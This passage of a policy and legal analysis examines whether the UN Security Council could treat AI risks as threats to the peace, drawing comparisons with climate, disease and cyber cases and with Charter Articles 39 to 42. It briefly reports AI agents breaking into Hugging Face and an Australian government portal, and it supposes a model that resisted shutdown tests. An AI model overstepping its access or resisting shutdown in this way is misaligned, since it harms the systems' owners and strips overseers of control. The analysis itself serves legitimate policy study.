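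The draft contained no Chapter VII measures, so Russia was objecting to a possible later use of the precedent. This was a reasonable concern, because the Council often builds on its earlier wording. But Ireland's ambassador, Geraldine Byrne Nason, had limited the draft to conflicts already on the agenda, "no more, no less". The sponsors could hardly have made it narrower while keeping it general.

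India's ambassador, T.S. Tirumurti, objected mainly to who would decide. Nearly all countries negotiate by consensus under the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, a 1992 treaty. In the Council, most developing countries would have no say, while several of the largest historical emitters would. He suspected that rich countries wanted to move the issue to the Council because they had not paid what they had promised, and he asked what the Council could do that the treaty process could not. The sponsors had an answer, at least for their own draft, because the treaty's members cannot instruct a peacekeeping mission.

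Zhang Jun, the Chinese ambassador who would later compare AI to a wild horse, accepted that droughts and food shortages can lead to conflict, but he called the longer causal chain from global climate change to a particular war "far from clear". He also proposed that the Council monitor whether developed countries were keeping their financial promises. This was probably more a debating point than a plan, but it exposed a weakness in the draft, which asked nothing of the countries most responsible for the problem. Kenya, on the other side of the vote, made the same complaint and wanted the Council to have the courage to deal with major emitters as well as their victims.

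Niger's ambassador, who was chairing the meeting, asked why the Council had adopted resolutions on COVID-19 when the World Health Organization already existed. India, Russia and China spoke after him, but none answered his question.

### Climate in country resolutions

General drafts on climate change failed, but the Council wrote about it in resolutions on particular places. The Global Observatory's *Climate Change in the Security Council* (2023) describes gradual progress through texts on the Lake Chad Basin, Mali, Darfur and West Africa. Peacekeeping mandates began to mention climate change in 2018, and by January 2026 such language covered 11 missions, according to the Danish Institute for International Studies' *Climate, Peace and Security in the UN Security Council* (2026).

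Security Council Report explains that climate language survives because permanent members are reluctant to veto a whole peacekeeping mission over one paragraph. In March 2022, three months after the veto, the Council told its mission in South Sudan to assess the risks that climate change posed to humanitarian aid. China and Russia disliked the provision but abstained, and the resolution passed with 13 votes. The drafters had already dropped a stronger passage about helping to prevent extreme weather from worsening communal violence.

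Climate language fared much worse in presidential statements, because any one member can block them and no mission depends on them. Four included it in 2021 and only one did in 2022. In December 2022 India, which wanted a statement on terrorism, agreed to stop opposing climate language in a statement Gabon wanted on African cooperation. Russia then blocked Gabon's text. France's fear of a setback proved partly right, but the effect of the veto is hard to isolate because Brazil also joined the Council in 2022 and strengthened the opposition.

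Negotiators sometimes settled disagreements by changing the wording. In 2022 Norway wanted the UN mission in Afghanistan to report on climate-related security risks. Brazil and India objected even to a weaker version. The United Arab Emirates then suggested replacing "climate change" with "drought", and everyone accepted it. Negotiators did the same in June 2026. After several drafts, the final text mentions natural disasters, water scarcity and environmental challenges, according to Security Council Report's *Afghanistan* (2026). The Council adopted it unanimously.

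A mission that reports on drought will probably collect much of the same information as one that reports on climate change. But supporters lose the general principle, which opponents wanted to block. The Danish institute now recommends wording such as "drought" in some cases and advises against seeking another general resolution.

The main reason is American policy. The United States threatened to block Germany's draft in 2020 but voted for Ireland's in 2021, and in September 2025 its president called climate change "the greatest con job ever perpetrated on the world". Security Council Report's *Climate, Peace and Security* (2025) names the United States, China and Russia as permanent members with strong reservations. Supporters have kept up an informal expert group, which studies particular countries and often meets shortly before the Council renews a mission. But Security Council Report's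 *Energy, Climate and Natural Resources*, an index of the Council's work on these subjects, lists 2026 meetings on energy, critical minerals and natural resources and none on climate change itself.

### HIV/AIDS and Ebola

The Security Council first treated a disease as a question of peace and security on 10 January 2000, when US Vice President Al Gore chaired a debate on AIDS in Africa. Security Council Report's *Energy, Security and Climate* compares that debate with the 2007 debate on climate because many people doubted that either subject belonged in the Council.

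But AIDS led to a resolution within about six months. On 17 July 2000 the Council unanimously adopted resolution 1308, which said that the pandemic, "if unchecked, may pose a risk to stability and security". This was weak wording for a disease that had already killed millions of people. The practical measures were also narrow. The Council wanted peacekeepers trained in prevention and encouraged governments to offer their troops voluntary, confidential testing and counselling.

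The resolution's narrow focus on peacekeepers helped. Peacekeepers could catch HIV or spread it, and their missions are the Council's own responsibility, so members did not have to settle who should run the world's response to AIDS. The Council updated the resolution in 2011 without much controversy.

By mid-September 2014 the Ebola outbreak in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone had killed more than 2,500 people, and the three countries' leaders had asked the UN to coordinate the response. On 18 September, with the American ambassador Samantha Power in the chair, the Council unanimously adopted resolution 2177. It had 130 co-sponsors, more than any previous Council resolution, according to Science's *U.N. Security Council passes historic resolution to confront Ebola*. The Council called on countries to send health workers and supplies, and not to isolate the three states.

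Ebola's connection with peace was easier to see than that of AIDS or climate change. Liberia and Sierra Leone had both come out of civil wars about a decade earlier, and the UN still had peacekeepers in Liberia. The Council warned that the outbreak could reverse peacebuilding gains and lead to civil unrest (United Nations, 2014). It returned to the disease in October 2018, when armed groups in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo were attacking the people who treated it. In resolution 2439, the Council condemned the attacks and demanded safe access for health workers.

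### COVID-19 and the hundred-day delay

On 23 March 2020 Guterres appealed for a worldwide ceasefire so that countries at war could deal with COVID-19. France and Tunisia drafted a resolution to support him. It should have been easy to agree on, since hardly any government would publicly oppose a truce during a pandemic.

The United States and China spent the spring arguing over the World Health Organization. The Trump administration accused China of hiding the outbreak and the organisation of helping China do so. China wanted the resolution to support the organisation by name. The United States refused and wanted a reference to transparency, which China took as an accusation. In May negotiators tried mentioning specialised health agencies without naming any, and the United States rejected that too.

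In the end the drafters left the organisation out. They instead cited a General Assembly resolution on the pandemic that mentions it, so that China could say the support was still there. The Council adopted resolution 2532 unanimously on 1 July, exactly one hundred days after Guterres's appeal. Members voted by mail, according to the UN Security Council's record of *Resolution 2532 (2020)* (2020). More than half a million people had died by then, according to UN News' *Stalled Security Council resolution adopted, backing UN’s global humanitarian ceasefire call* (2020). Pavone, in *Security Council Resolution 2532 (2020) on COVID-19*, calls the negotiations "exhausting" and the delay extreme.

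The Council demanded an immediate halt to fighting in all the situations on its agenda, except for operations against groups such as Islamic State, and called for a humanitarian pause of at least 90 days. Most of the wars continued. No one can know whether a resolution in April would have done better, but several armed groups had announced temporary ceasefires that spring, and some had expired by July. In February 2021, after Biden took office, the Council unanimously adopted a second, British-drafted resolution calling for pauses in fighting to deliver vaccines.

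### The worse disease got the weaker wording

The Council's sentences on Ebola and COVID-19 look alike at first. The table compares the Ebola text, as reprinted by the German political journal Blätter, with the COVID-19 text that the UN Security Council (2020) circulated.

| Part of the sentence | Ebola, resolution 2177 (2014) | COVID-19, resolution 2532 (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| What the Council is doing | "Determining that" | "Considering that" |
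| What it is describing | "the unprecedented extent of the Ebola outbreak in Africa" | "the unprecedented extent of the COVID-19 pandemic" |
| What it finds | "constitutes a threat to international peace and security" | "is likely to endanger the maintenance of international peace and security" |

In 2014 the Council made a finding about the present, whereas in 2020 it gave an opinion about what would probably happen. In 2020 it also avoided the word "threat", which matters for the Council's legal powers because it appears in Article 39.

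Politics probably explains the difference. The severity of the diseases cannot, because COVID-19 had killed about two hundred times as many people by the time of the vote. The Ebola finding concerned an outbreak in Africa for which no permanent member could expect to be blamed. In 2020, however, the American government was blaming China for the pandemic almost daily. If the Council had called the pandemic a threat to the peace, someone would soon have asked who was responsible, so China had a strong reason to prefer softer language. Proving this would require the negotiators' papers, but it fits what is known about the dispute better than any medical explanation does.

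### Cyber attacks: many meetings and no text

Cyber security came to the Council through informal meetings. Spain and Senegal held the first Arria-formula meeting on it in November 2016. In March 2020 Estonia, Britain and the United States used closed consultations to raise an October 2019 attack that had disabled thousands of Georgian websites and disrupted television broadcasts. They blamed Russian military intelligence. Russia denied it, and the Council did nothing further. Estonia and Indonesia each organised another informal meeting on cyber security in 2020.

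Estonia, the target of a large cyber attack in 2007, made cyber security a priority of its two years on the Council. On 29 June 2021 its prime minister, Kaja Kallas, chaired the Council's first open debate on the subject, held by video link. Estonia had also drafted a statement, but it had failed before the debate. Members broadly agreed that attacks on hospitals, power grids and other essential services were dangerous, but they agreed much less about which rules applied. Western governments wanted countries to follow existing international law and the voluntary norms that the General Assembly had already endorsed, while Russia wanted a new treaty.

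South Korea held the second open debate on cyber threats on 20 June 2024. It wanted the Council to monitor these threats regularly, as it does other threats to peace. Russia preferred to leave the matter to the General Assembly's working group on cyber security, which Russia had helped to create and which was open to every UN member.

That November, seven members, including Britain, France and the United States, called the most focused meeting, on ransomware attacks against hospitals. In such an attack, criminals lock an organisation's computers and demand money to unlock them. The head of the World Health Organization told the Council that these attacks could be a matter of life and death. American officials accused Russia of letting the criminals work from its territory, and Russia rejected the accusation. In January 2025 the United States and others held an informal meeting on commercial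 spyware.

None of these meetings produced a resolution or presidential statement. In July 2025, however, the General Assembly's working group agreed to set up a permanent successor, due to start work in 2026, so governments that want to keep the subject out of the Council can now point to an established body elsewhere.

### Why the culprit matters

The Council usually has to know who carried out a cyber attack before it can act. Attackers route their work through computers in other countries and copy each other's methods. At the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea, malicious software disrupted the opening ceremony, and the attackers had planted clues in it that pointed to North Korea. American prosecutors later charged Russian officers. The best evidence often comes from intelligence agencies, which don't want to reveal how they got it, and other governments may not believe an accusation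 without seeing the evidence. The UN has no cyber equivalent of the inspectors who examine the site of a suspected chemical attack.

Better evidence might not be enough, because the permanent members carry out cyber operations themselves. Experts widely attribute Stuxnet, a program discovered in 2010 that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, to the United States and Israel. Britain and the United States blame Russia for NotPetya, which hit Ukraine in 2017 and then spread to companies around the world. Western governments accused China of a huge intrusion into Microsoft's email software in 2021. Britain and France openly have offensive cyber forces. A permanent member that supports a broad rule against cyber attacks may therefore give up a tool it uses, and other states may accuse it of an attack at the next meeting.

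The Council's work on North Korea shows what it can do when neither problem gets in the way. It had already imposed sanctions on the country for its nuclear weapons, and a panel of experts monitored them. In 2024 the panel reported that it was investigating 58 suspected North Korean attacks on cryptocurrency companies between 2017 and 2023, worth about $3 billion. The panel was looking for money that might pay for weapons, so the Council did not need a general position on cyber security. Russia then vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate on 28 March 2024.

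The permanent members have found it easier to discuss cyber incidents in pairs than in the Council. In 2013 the United States and Russia set up a direct line for such incidents, more than a decade before the American and Chinese governments announced a similar channel for AI. The Obama administration used the line in 2016 to warn Russia about interference in the American election. The warning reached Russia but did not settle the dispute.

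### Comparing the cases

The table compares the subjects on five features that might explain why the Council acted on some and not others.

| Subject | Visible emergency | Consenting affected state | Permanent member's interests at stake | Rival forum | Concrete task for the Council |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Mostly gradual | Yes, including Niger and the Pacific islands | High: energy, emissions and money | Strong: a treaty with nearly universal membership | Clear in single missions, disputed in general |
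| HIV/AIDS | Severe but slow | Broad African support | Low | World Health Organization | Protect peacekeepers |
| Ebola | Yes | Yes, three governments asked for help | Low | World Health Organization | Send help and keep routes open |
| COVID-19 | Yes, worldwide | Broad support for a ceasefire | High, but mostly about blame | World Health Organization | Stop the fighting |
| Cyber attacks | Occasionally | Sometimes, as with Georgia | High: their own operations | General Assembly working group, now a permanent forum | Unclear without a culprit |
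| AI, loss of control | Incidents, but no disaster | Australia was affected but is not known to have asked the Council to act | High: industry and military power | Scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Unclear |

These cases are too few to prove anything, but they rule out some simple explanations. AIDS had been spreading for two decades when the Council acted, so the Council does not need a sudden emergency to act. Niger suffered from climate change and helped write the draft resolution that Russia vetoed, so the support of an affected state is not enough. The Council acted on all three diseases even though the World Health Organization already existed, so having a specialized agency does not prevent Council action.

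The permanent members' interests explain the results best. The Council adopted resolutions on AIDS and Ebola, which didn't threaten those interests, but failed to adopt one on climate change or cyber attacks, which did. It also adopted a resolution on COVID-19 despite a dispute between the United States and China, because the dispute was over a few words that the drafters could remove without affecting the resolution's call for a ceasefire. None of the disease resolutions required a permanent member to change its industry, armed forces or health policy.

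### Where AI fits, and where it does not

AI has had incidents, but none that most people would recognise as an emergency. When Ebola spread, health workers could count cases and deaths, and every government understood the figures. Few people other than security specialists can make much sense of the records of the break-in at Hugging Face. A worse incident might convince more governments that there is an emergency, as the growing death toll from Ebola did in 2014.

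But Ebola is a poor guide to how quickly the Council would need to act on AI. When the Council acted, about six months after the outbreak became known, doctors could still contain the disease by isolating patients and tracing their contacts. The Hugging Face incident was over in five days. A serious loss of control could do most of its harm before the Council's fifteen governments had agreed on a draft. If Bengio is right that companies have no convincing solution to the risks, waiting for a visible disaster, which was already a bad policy for Ebola, would be much worse for AI.

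Australia comes closest to the affected states in West Africa, because an OpenAI agent entered one of its government portals. Liberia needed doctors, beds and open airports, which other countries could provide once Liberia agreed. If Australia had asked the Council for help, it would mainly have needed records and cooperation from a company in the United States, so the consent that mattered would have been American. Island states that ask for action on climate change face the same difficulty, because they cannot shut down the power stations that cause the damage.

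AI resembles disease in one respect that bears on the permanent members' interests, which is that no government gains from an epidemic or from an AI agent that nobody controls. The incident channel between the United States and China suggests that both see this. The comparison with cyber attacks is too pessimistic here, because a state that hacks a rival wants the attack to succeed. OpenAI did not want its agents to attack Hugging Face, and it could say so without admitting to a hostile act.

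AI differs from a disease like Ebola, though, because the American and Chinese governments expect frontier AI to bring them wealth and military strength. They therefore have reasons to accept some risk and to distrust limits that a rival might evade. In this way AI is more like fossil fuels. But it could be easier to deal with than climate change, because fewer countries would have to agree. Every country produces emissions, while a deal between the United States and China would cover nearly all the most capable models, though it would also leave the Council with less to do.

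The argument that the issue belongs in another forum is weaker for AI than it was for climate change. India could point to a climate treaty under which almost every country negotiated commitments, whereas the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue on AI cannot give orders or respond to an emergency. India's objection about who decides still applies, because the five governments with vetoes include the two with the most to lose from strict AI rules. Kenya's complaint about the climate draft would also apply if the Council told poorer countries how to use AI and asked nothing of the countries that build it.

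The Council has the most trouble finding something practical to do. For AIDS, Ebola and COVID-19, it asked for things that governments already knew how to do, such as testing soldiers, sending nurses or stopping an offensive, and it did not need to understand virology to ask. It could make similarly practical requests about some misuse of AI, such as asking its missions to keep a log of false videos that endanger peacekeepers. For loss of control over AI systems, most of the experts who would have to respond work for the companies that built the systems, and the Council has no staff of its own to send.

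Changing the words would not help much with a resolution on loss of control either, because without AI it would have no subject. Rewording did work for Afghanistan, where members who could not agree on "climate change" wrote "drought", and the mission still had something useful to report. They could likewise write "false information" instead of "AI-generated disinformation" in a peacekeeping mandate.

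## Could AI legally be a threat to the peace?

Under the UN Charter, the Security Council could probably find that some dangers from AI are threats to the peace. It has already made such findings about terrorism, piracy and Ebola, and the Charter does not limit the Council's powers to particular weapons or technologies. The legal case is weaker when the harm is predicted but has not yet happened, as when a company trains a system it may be unable to control.

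### What Article 39 lets the Council do

Article 39, the first article of Chapter VII of the UN Charter, gives the Security Council the task of deciding whether there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or aggression. To make this decision, called an Article 39 determination, the Council does not need a complaint from a state, a court's approval or proof that anyone has broken the law.

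After determining that a threat to the peace exists, the Council "shall make recommendations, or decide what measures shall be taken". It can ask states to act or order them to under Articles 41 and 42. The determination alone does not oblige states to do anything. After its 2014 determination on Ebola, the Council mostly asked governments for help.

A permanent member can veto a determination that a threat to the peace exists, even when the threat comes from its own territory, but under Chapter VI a party to a dispute must abstain from voting. If Australia brought a dispute with the United States over the Medicare breach, the United States would formally have to abstain from a vote to recommend a settlement, but it could still veto a determination that the same breach threatened the peace.

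The international lawyer de Souza Dias (2021), in *Applying Chapters VI and VII of the Charter of the United Nations*, argues that the three terms in Article 39 differ mainly in how severe the situation is and how close it is to violence. Aggression usually means a serious use of military force by a state. The Council has rarely found a breach of the peace, and only after fighting had begun, as when Iraq invaded Kuwait. She thinks the Council could stretch both terms to cover some cyber operations, but "threat to the peace" is the broadest of the three and the most likely to cover AI.

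### Why the Charter has no definition

When governments drafted the Charter in San Francisco in 1945, some wanted it to list acts of aggression that would make the Council step in automatically. The idea had considerable support, but the committee responsible rejected it. According to the United Nations Information Organizations' *Documents of the United Nations Conference on International Organization* (1945), most members thought military technology was changing too fast for a complete list. They also thought that the Council might take unlisted acts less seriously, that an aggressor could plan around the wording, and that automatic action might come too soon. The committee left to the Council "the entire decision" about what counts as aggression, a breach of the peace or a threat to it.

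The argument was mainly about aggression, but its point about technology applies well to AI, because a list of threats written in 1945 would not have included software.

The same record partly supports a narrower reading. When the committee explained why the Council could hold back from enforcement, it was thinking "above all" of a threat of war. A government could therefore argue that the drafters never meant the article to cover an epidemic or a runaway computer program. But the drafters did not write "threat of war" into the article, and the Council stopped reading it that way long ago.

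### How the meaning grew

On 31 January 1992, the UN Security Council met for the first time at the level of heads of state and government. In a statement issued that day, its members agreed that the absence of war does not in itself ensure peace, and that non-military sources of instability, whether economic, social, humanitarian or ecological, "have become threats to peace and security".

This very broad language could easily cover the effects of AI on jobs or public trust. But in the next sentence the leaders gave the work of solving such problems to the UN's members as a whole, "working through the appropriate bodies". They accepted that these problems can threaten peace without agreeing that the Council should solve them, which is close to what Brazil now argues about AI. The statement also carries less legal weight than a resolution. Nearly thirty years later, Russia and China opposed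 a general resolution on climate and security, although their leaders had accepted the word "ecological" in 1992.

The leaders were firmer about weapons of mass destruction. They found that the proliferation of all such weapons "constitutes a threat" to international peace and security, and they promised to work against the spread of technology for researching or producing them. In 2004, the Council repeated the finding in resolution 1540 and imposed binding duties on every state.

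The 1992 statement expressed only "deep concern" about terrorism. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people, the Council, in resolution 1373, treated any act of international terrorism as a threat to the peace.

De Souza Dias's other examples include piracy, food crises, and trafficking in drugs and small arms. She also lists HIV, which is questionable because the Council's wording on that disease was weak. The Council's phrase for COVID-19, "likely to endanger", comes from Chapter VI, where it describes disputes that the Council may investigate or help to settle. Members could use the same phrase about AI to express alarm without clearly opening the way to action under Chapter VII.

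De Souza Dias concludes from this practice that a threat needs at least an indirect link to armed conflict, violence or material harm to people, objects or the environment. This describes what the Council has done so far, and the Council could go beyond it. The test is still useful for AI because it distinguishes stealing a database from disabling a hospital.

### Is there any legal limit?

On one view, a threat to the peace exists whenever the Council votes that it does, whatever outside experts think of the evidence. Security Council Report calls these determinations "fundamentally political rather than strictly legal".

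The best-known challenge to this view came from Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb on trial at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY). He argued that the Council, which had set up the tribunal in 1993, had no power to create a court. The trial judges refused to rule on the argument, partly because they considered it a political question.

The appeal judges disagreed in the ICTY's *Decision on the Defence Motion for Interlocutory Appeal on Jurisdiction* (1995). They held that the Council is not "unbound by law", because a treaty created it and gave it specific powers. They accepted that a threat to the peace is "more of a political concept" than aggression, but held that the Council must stay "within the limits of the Purposes and Principles" of the Charter when it finds such a threat.

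The judges did not explain how tight those limits are. They had no need to, because a war was plainly going on in the former Yugoslavia and Tadić had dropped his objection to the Council's finding about it. They also expected little room for judges to review the Council's decisions, except perhaps where there was "a manifest contradiction" with the purposes and principles. Tadić lost his appeal. The decision is good authority that limits exist, but it gives little guidance on where they lie.

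The 1945 record fits this reading fairly well. The committee rejected amendments spelling out the Council's duty to respect the purposes and principles, but only because that duty, now in Article 24, already appeared elsewhere in the text.

The UN Charter's purposes help those who want early action on AI, because they include the "prevention" of threats to the peace as well as their removal. Its principles, which include the sovereign equality of states, could help those who object. If the Council condemned one country's AI laboratory but ignored an identical one elsewhere, its determination would be easier to attack than if it had applied the same test to both.

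Even a good objection might never reach a judge. As the ICTY noted, the International Court of Justice has said it has no power to review decisions of UN bodies, although it will consider their validity when a case before it depends on them. A person facing trial or sanctions might raise such an objection in another court, as Tadić did. Otherwise, the limits matter mostly as arguments in negotiations and as a reason a government might give for not complying.

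### Is AI regulation a domestic matter?

A government could also object that its regulation of AI companies is a domestic matter. Article 2(7) of the Charter bars the UN from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state". Whether to let a company train an AI model would normally be such a matter.

But the same paragraph exempts enforcement measures under Chapter VII. Once the Council has determined that there is a threat to the peace and ordered such measures, a state cannot refuse to comply because the subject is domestic. Civil wars are also domestic, and the ICTY pointed out that the Council had treated them as threats to the peace since the Congo crisis of the early 1960s.

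The exception in Article 2(7) covers only enforcement measures under Chapter VII, so a recommendation falls outside it. The ICTY took the same view of provisional measures under Article 40, with which the Council can ask the parties to pause while it decides what to do. A state would therefore have a stronger legal objection to a request to pause a training run than to a binding order to stop it. This matters little in practice, because a state can ignore a request. The United States doesn't need Article 2(7) to block an order either, since it has a veto.

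### What would the Council call a threat?

The Council must name the threat in a determination, but it has considerable freedom in how it does so. It has made findings about particular situations, a state's conduct and general phenomena.

| Subject of the finding | Earlier example | Possible version for AI |
|---|---|---|
| A situation | The Ebola outbreak in Africa, 2014 | A series of break-ins by AI agents at hospitals or power companies |
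| A state's conduct | Libya's failure to show that it had renounced terrorism, 1992 | A government's refusal to stop a company whose agents keep attacking other countries |
| A general phenomenon | The proliferation of weapons of mass destruction, 1992 and 2004 | The use of AI by armed groups to make biological weapons |

AI as a whole would be a bad subject for a determination of a threat to the peace. Peacekeepers use the technology, nearly every country wants more of it, and a finding that covered all of it would leave unclear what anyone should stop doing. It would also be open to the objection Russia made over climate change, that a general finding can serve as a pretext for action against almost any country.

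Loss of control over an AI system best fits a finding that a situation threatens the peace, because Article 39 requires the Council to decide whether a threat exists, not who caused it. The Council found that the Ebola outbreak was a threat even though nobody intended it. The lack of a culprit makes loss of control politically awkward for the Council but doesn't legally prevent it from finding a threat.

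A finding about a state's conduct requires more evidence. According to Security Council Report, accusers can hold a government responsible for a cyber attack only if they show that it controlled, funded or supported the attackers, or at least knew about and tolerated them. The Council could apply a looser standard because its determinations are not court rulings, but it would then have more trouble persuading other governments to act on them.

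In its September 2026 report, the Center on International Cooperation describes AI's implications for Article 39 as "underdeveloped" and recommends that the Council clarify them. It also argues that governments help form customary international law when they keep repeating ideas such as "meaningful human control" in Council debates. This may be true of rules on weapons, but an Article 39 determination requires a Council vote, so speeches alone cannot produce one.

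Security Council Report (March 2026) describes the UN Charter as technology-neutral and quotes the International Court of Justice's opinion that the Charter's rules on force apply "regardless of the weapons employed". For its main point about Article 39, it cites de Souza Dias, who was writing about cyber attacks five years earlier. Arguments about AI therefore have to rely on analogies with other threats, which work better in some cases than in others.

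### An armed group designs a pathogen with AI's help

The easiest case is a group that uses a chatbot to work on a pathogen, because the Council has already found that terrorism and the spread of biological weapons threaten the peace. The group could fit both findings without the Council having to decide anything new about AI. The 1992 promise by Council members to stop the spread of technology for weapons research might also support a finding that the AI model itself threatens the peace, if the model gave the group help it could not get elsewhere.

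A sceptic would object that the Council might be acting too early. De Souza Dias thinks that a threat implies imminence, and a group that has only asked a chatbot a few alarming questions is far from having a weapon. If general help with biology were enough, textbooks and laboratory equipment would count as threats too. The objection is much weaker once the group has materials and trained people, but it remains a good objection to a finding that AI models threaten the peace merely because they can explain biology. The case would therefore justify action against the group without establishing much about AI.

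### An army uses AI to choose targets

The Council can build on an earlier determination that a war threatens the peace. It has based sanctions over Darfur, in Sudan, on such a determination since 2004, and Slovenia's president named Sudan as one of the testing grounds for military technology. If a warring party killed many civilians by striking targets that software had picked and people had hardly checked, the harm would be physical and the culprit fairly easy to identify. The Council could then find that the practice was making an existing threat worse.

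When a military uses AI to pick targets in a war, the war is a threat to the peace with or without the AI. A separate determination that the software is a threat could suggest that the same strikes would be acceptable if an officer had picked the targets by hand, which is a good reason not to make one. The resolution could still mention AI, because the Council may need to name a practice in order to demand that it stop.

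A war can also be on the Security Council's agenda for years without the Council formally determining that it threatens the peace. Russia can veto such a determination about its war in Ukraine, and could still do so even if there were evidence that its drones choose their own targets.

### An AI agent breaks into a foreign government's systems

The Medicare breach of June 2026 is a real example, and no government seems to have intended it. Supporters of a determination could reply that Article 39 does not require intent, and that the next agent might reach something more important than health statistics. De Souza Dias thinks that attacks on hospitals and other vital services could qualify as threats to the peace. Her examples include NotPetya, which shut down automatic sensors at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in 2017, forcing staff to monitor radiation by hand. An intrusion could also lead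 to war more directly, because a government that finds an intruder in its power grid may assume that a rival sent it and retaliate.

The Australian breach falls well short of this. Its direct effects were minor, and there is no sign that it brought Australia and the United States closer to conflict. De Souza Dias is unsure whether damage to data alone can be a threat to the peace, although she expects the distinction between physical and other harm to matter less in future. If the Council called one such breach a threat, much ordinary hacking would qualify too.

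A series of break-ins would be a much better case, especially if the agents disabled equipment or the government where the company is based ignored warnings. States have agreed that they should not knowingly let others use their territory for unlawful acts online. De Souza Dias applies a similar idea to the SolarWinds hack, which the United States blamed on Russia. Even if Russia had no part in the hack, she writes, the two countries could have a dispute over whether Russia failed to prevent it. After a first incident, the American government could fairly say that it did not know what a company's agents were doing, but by the fifth it could not.

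For a single breach, the Council can take the milder step of investigating under Article 34, which covers situations that "might lead to international friction" and does not require it to find a threat to the peace.

### A government allows a risky training run

The hardest case is one in which nothing has gone wrong yet. Suppose a company plans to train a system far more capable than any that exists, its own researchers admit they may be unable to control it, and the government lets the company go ahead.

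Those who want the Council to determine that AI is a threat to the peace could start with the word "prevention" in the Charter's purposes. The Council called proliferation a threat before terrorists had used a nuclear weapon. The Libyan precedent suggests that a government's failure to act can also be enough. Security Council Report adds that the risks of a new technology may become clear only after people are using it widely, when they are harder to contain. If nobody could stop an AI system once it was running, the Council would have to act beforehand.

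The opposing argument is that the Council would be imposing punishment based on a forecast. Experts disagree about how likely a disaster is, and the link to violence depends on a system that does not exist. The evidence was stronger in the earlier examples. The effects of nuclear bombs were known, and investigators had already linked Libyan officials to the bombing of two airliners when the Council acted against Libya. If an unmeasured risk of catastrophe were enough to justify action, the Council could, by the same reasoning, act against a laboratory that studies dangerous viruses.

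A more conventional argument might succeed where this one fails. A rival government that believed the warnings might sabotage or bomb the data centre before the company finished. The tension between the two countries would then be a threat of war as the UN Charter's drafters understood it in 1945, and the Council could act on it without deciding whether the fears about the system were correct.

Without such a crisis, a determination would still be lawful on the view that leaves everything to the Council's judgement. It would probably be lawful on the ICTY's view too, since an honest attempt to prevent a catastrophe does not plainly contradict the Charter's purposes. But it would be convincing only with evidence about the particular system, such as tests in which an earlier version resisted shutdown, and the company would hold most of that evidence.

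## What binding rules on advanced AI could the Council impose?

After an Article 39 determination, the Security Council can give binding orders to all 193 UN members, and through them it can reach companies, data centres and chip factories. It has twice set general rules for all states, on terrorism in 2001 and on weapons of mass destruction in 2004. A similar resolution could usefully tighten the law against using AI to make biological weapons. It would do much less about loss of control over AI, because governments have not agreed which systems to restrict or how to inspect them, and the leading developers are in two countries that have a veto.

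### How an order would reach a company

The Council gives orders to states, which must then apply them to companies. To stop a firm from training an AI model, the Council would order the firm's government to stop the training, and that government would have to use its own laws to do so. The Council could also order every other government to deny the firm money and equipment. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a comparison of international security agreements, notes that states must report to the UN on how they have carried out sanctions.

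Article 25 of the United Nations Charter requires members to carry out the Council's decisions, and Article 103 places that duty above their duties under any other international agreement. In 1992, Libya relied on an aviation treaty to avoid handing over two men suspected of bombing an airliner. The International Court of Justice declined to protect Libya because the Council had by then ordered it to cooperate. A government bound by treaty to allow free trade in computer chips would likewise have to block a shipment if the Council ordered it to.

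Private parties have sometimes done better in other courts. In 2008 the European Union's highest court ruled for Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman whose assets the EU had frozen because he was on a Security Council sanctions list. Kadi had never had a real chance to contest the evidence. An AI company on such a list could make the same argument and could afford good lawyers.

| Measure | Against a company | Against a data centre | Against the chip supply chain |
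|---|---|---|---|
| Provisional measures (Article 40) | Its government suspends a training run or a release | The operator preserves machines and records until experts arrive | Governments hold disputed shipments |
| Measures short of force (Article 41) | States freeze its funds and ban business with it | States cut its network connections | States stop selling chips, chip-making machines and repairs |
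| Force (Article 42) | Little direct use | Armed forces seize or destroy it | Navies stop ships carrying chips |

Under Article 40, the Council can "call upon" parties to take provisional measures. These typically include withdrawing troops, according to the United Nations' *Actions with Respect to Threats to the Peace*. Lawyers disagree about whether "call upon" can create a duty. In July 2006 the Council avoided the argument by stating, in resolution 1696, that it was acting under Article 40 to make it mandatory for Iran to suspend uranium enrichment. The resolution, which Iran ignored, is probably the closest precedent for ordering a state to pause work on a dangerous technology.

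Article 41 gives the Council its widest choice of measures. It mentions the interruption of trade and of "telegraphic, radio, and other means of communication", which would fairly clearly include cutting a data centre off from the internet. The list is only illustrative, as the judges in the Tadić case held when they found that Article 41 allowed the Council to create a court. In December 2017 the Council in effect banned the sale of AI chips to North Korea by prohibiting exports in two broad customs categories that include computers and microchips.

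A wider embargo on chips could work unusually well, because only a few companies make the most advanced ones and the machines that produce them. But it would take effect slowly against a country that already had plenty of chips, and it would not affect a model that was already running.

The Council has no army, so under Article 42 it authorises willing states to use force. They could bomb a data centre, but copies of the model might survive elsewhere. Force is also unrealistic against the countries where most frontier AI companies are based, because they have nuclear weapons and vetoes.

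### Rules for every state

Until 2001 the Council's binding orders addressed particular conflicts. *The Security Council as World Legislator* (Marschik, 2005) argues that even when the Council set up war-crimes courts or settled a border, it was trying to restore peace in a specific place. The Council then began to adopt what lawyers call legislative resolutions, which impose general duties on all states.

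The UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1373 seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It requires every state to make financing terrorism a crime, freeze terrorists' funds, refuse them safe haven and bring them to justice. These duties have no end date. The Council took much of the wording on financing from a 1999 treaty that only four countries had ratified at the time, so it bound all states to rules that most had not yet accepted.

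A committee of all fifteen Council members monitors compliance. It asked every state for a report within 90 days, sent back questions and later acquired expert staff who visit countries, but it cannot punish anyone. All UN members had sent in at least one report by 2003, though the reports show only what governments say they have done. India complained in 2004 that the reporting had produced "burdensome bureaucratic structures without commensurate results on the ground". The resolution does not define terrorism, and human rights groups have accused some governments of using it against peaceful opponents.

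The second example is UN Security Council *Resolution 1540 (2004)*, which bars states from helping terrorists or other non-state actors obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also pass and enforce laws against making, acquiring or using these weapons, guard dangerous materials, and control exports.

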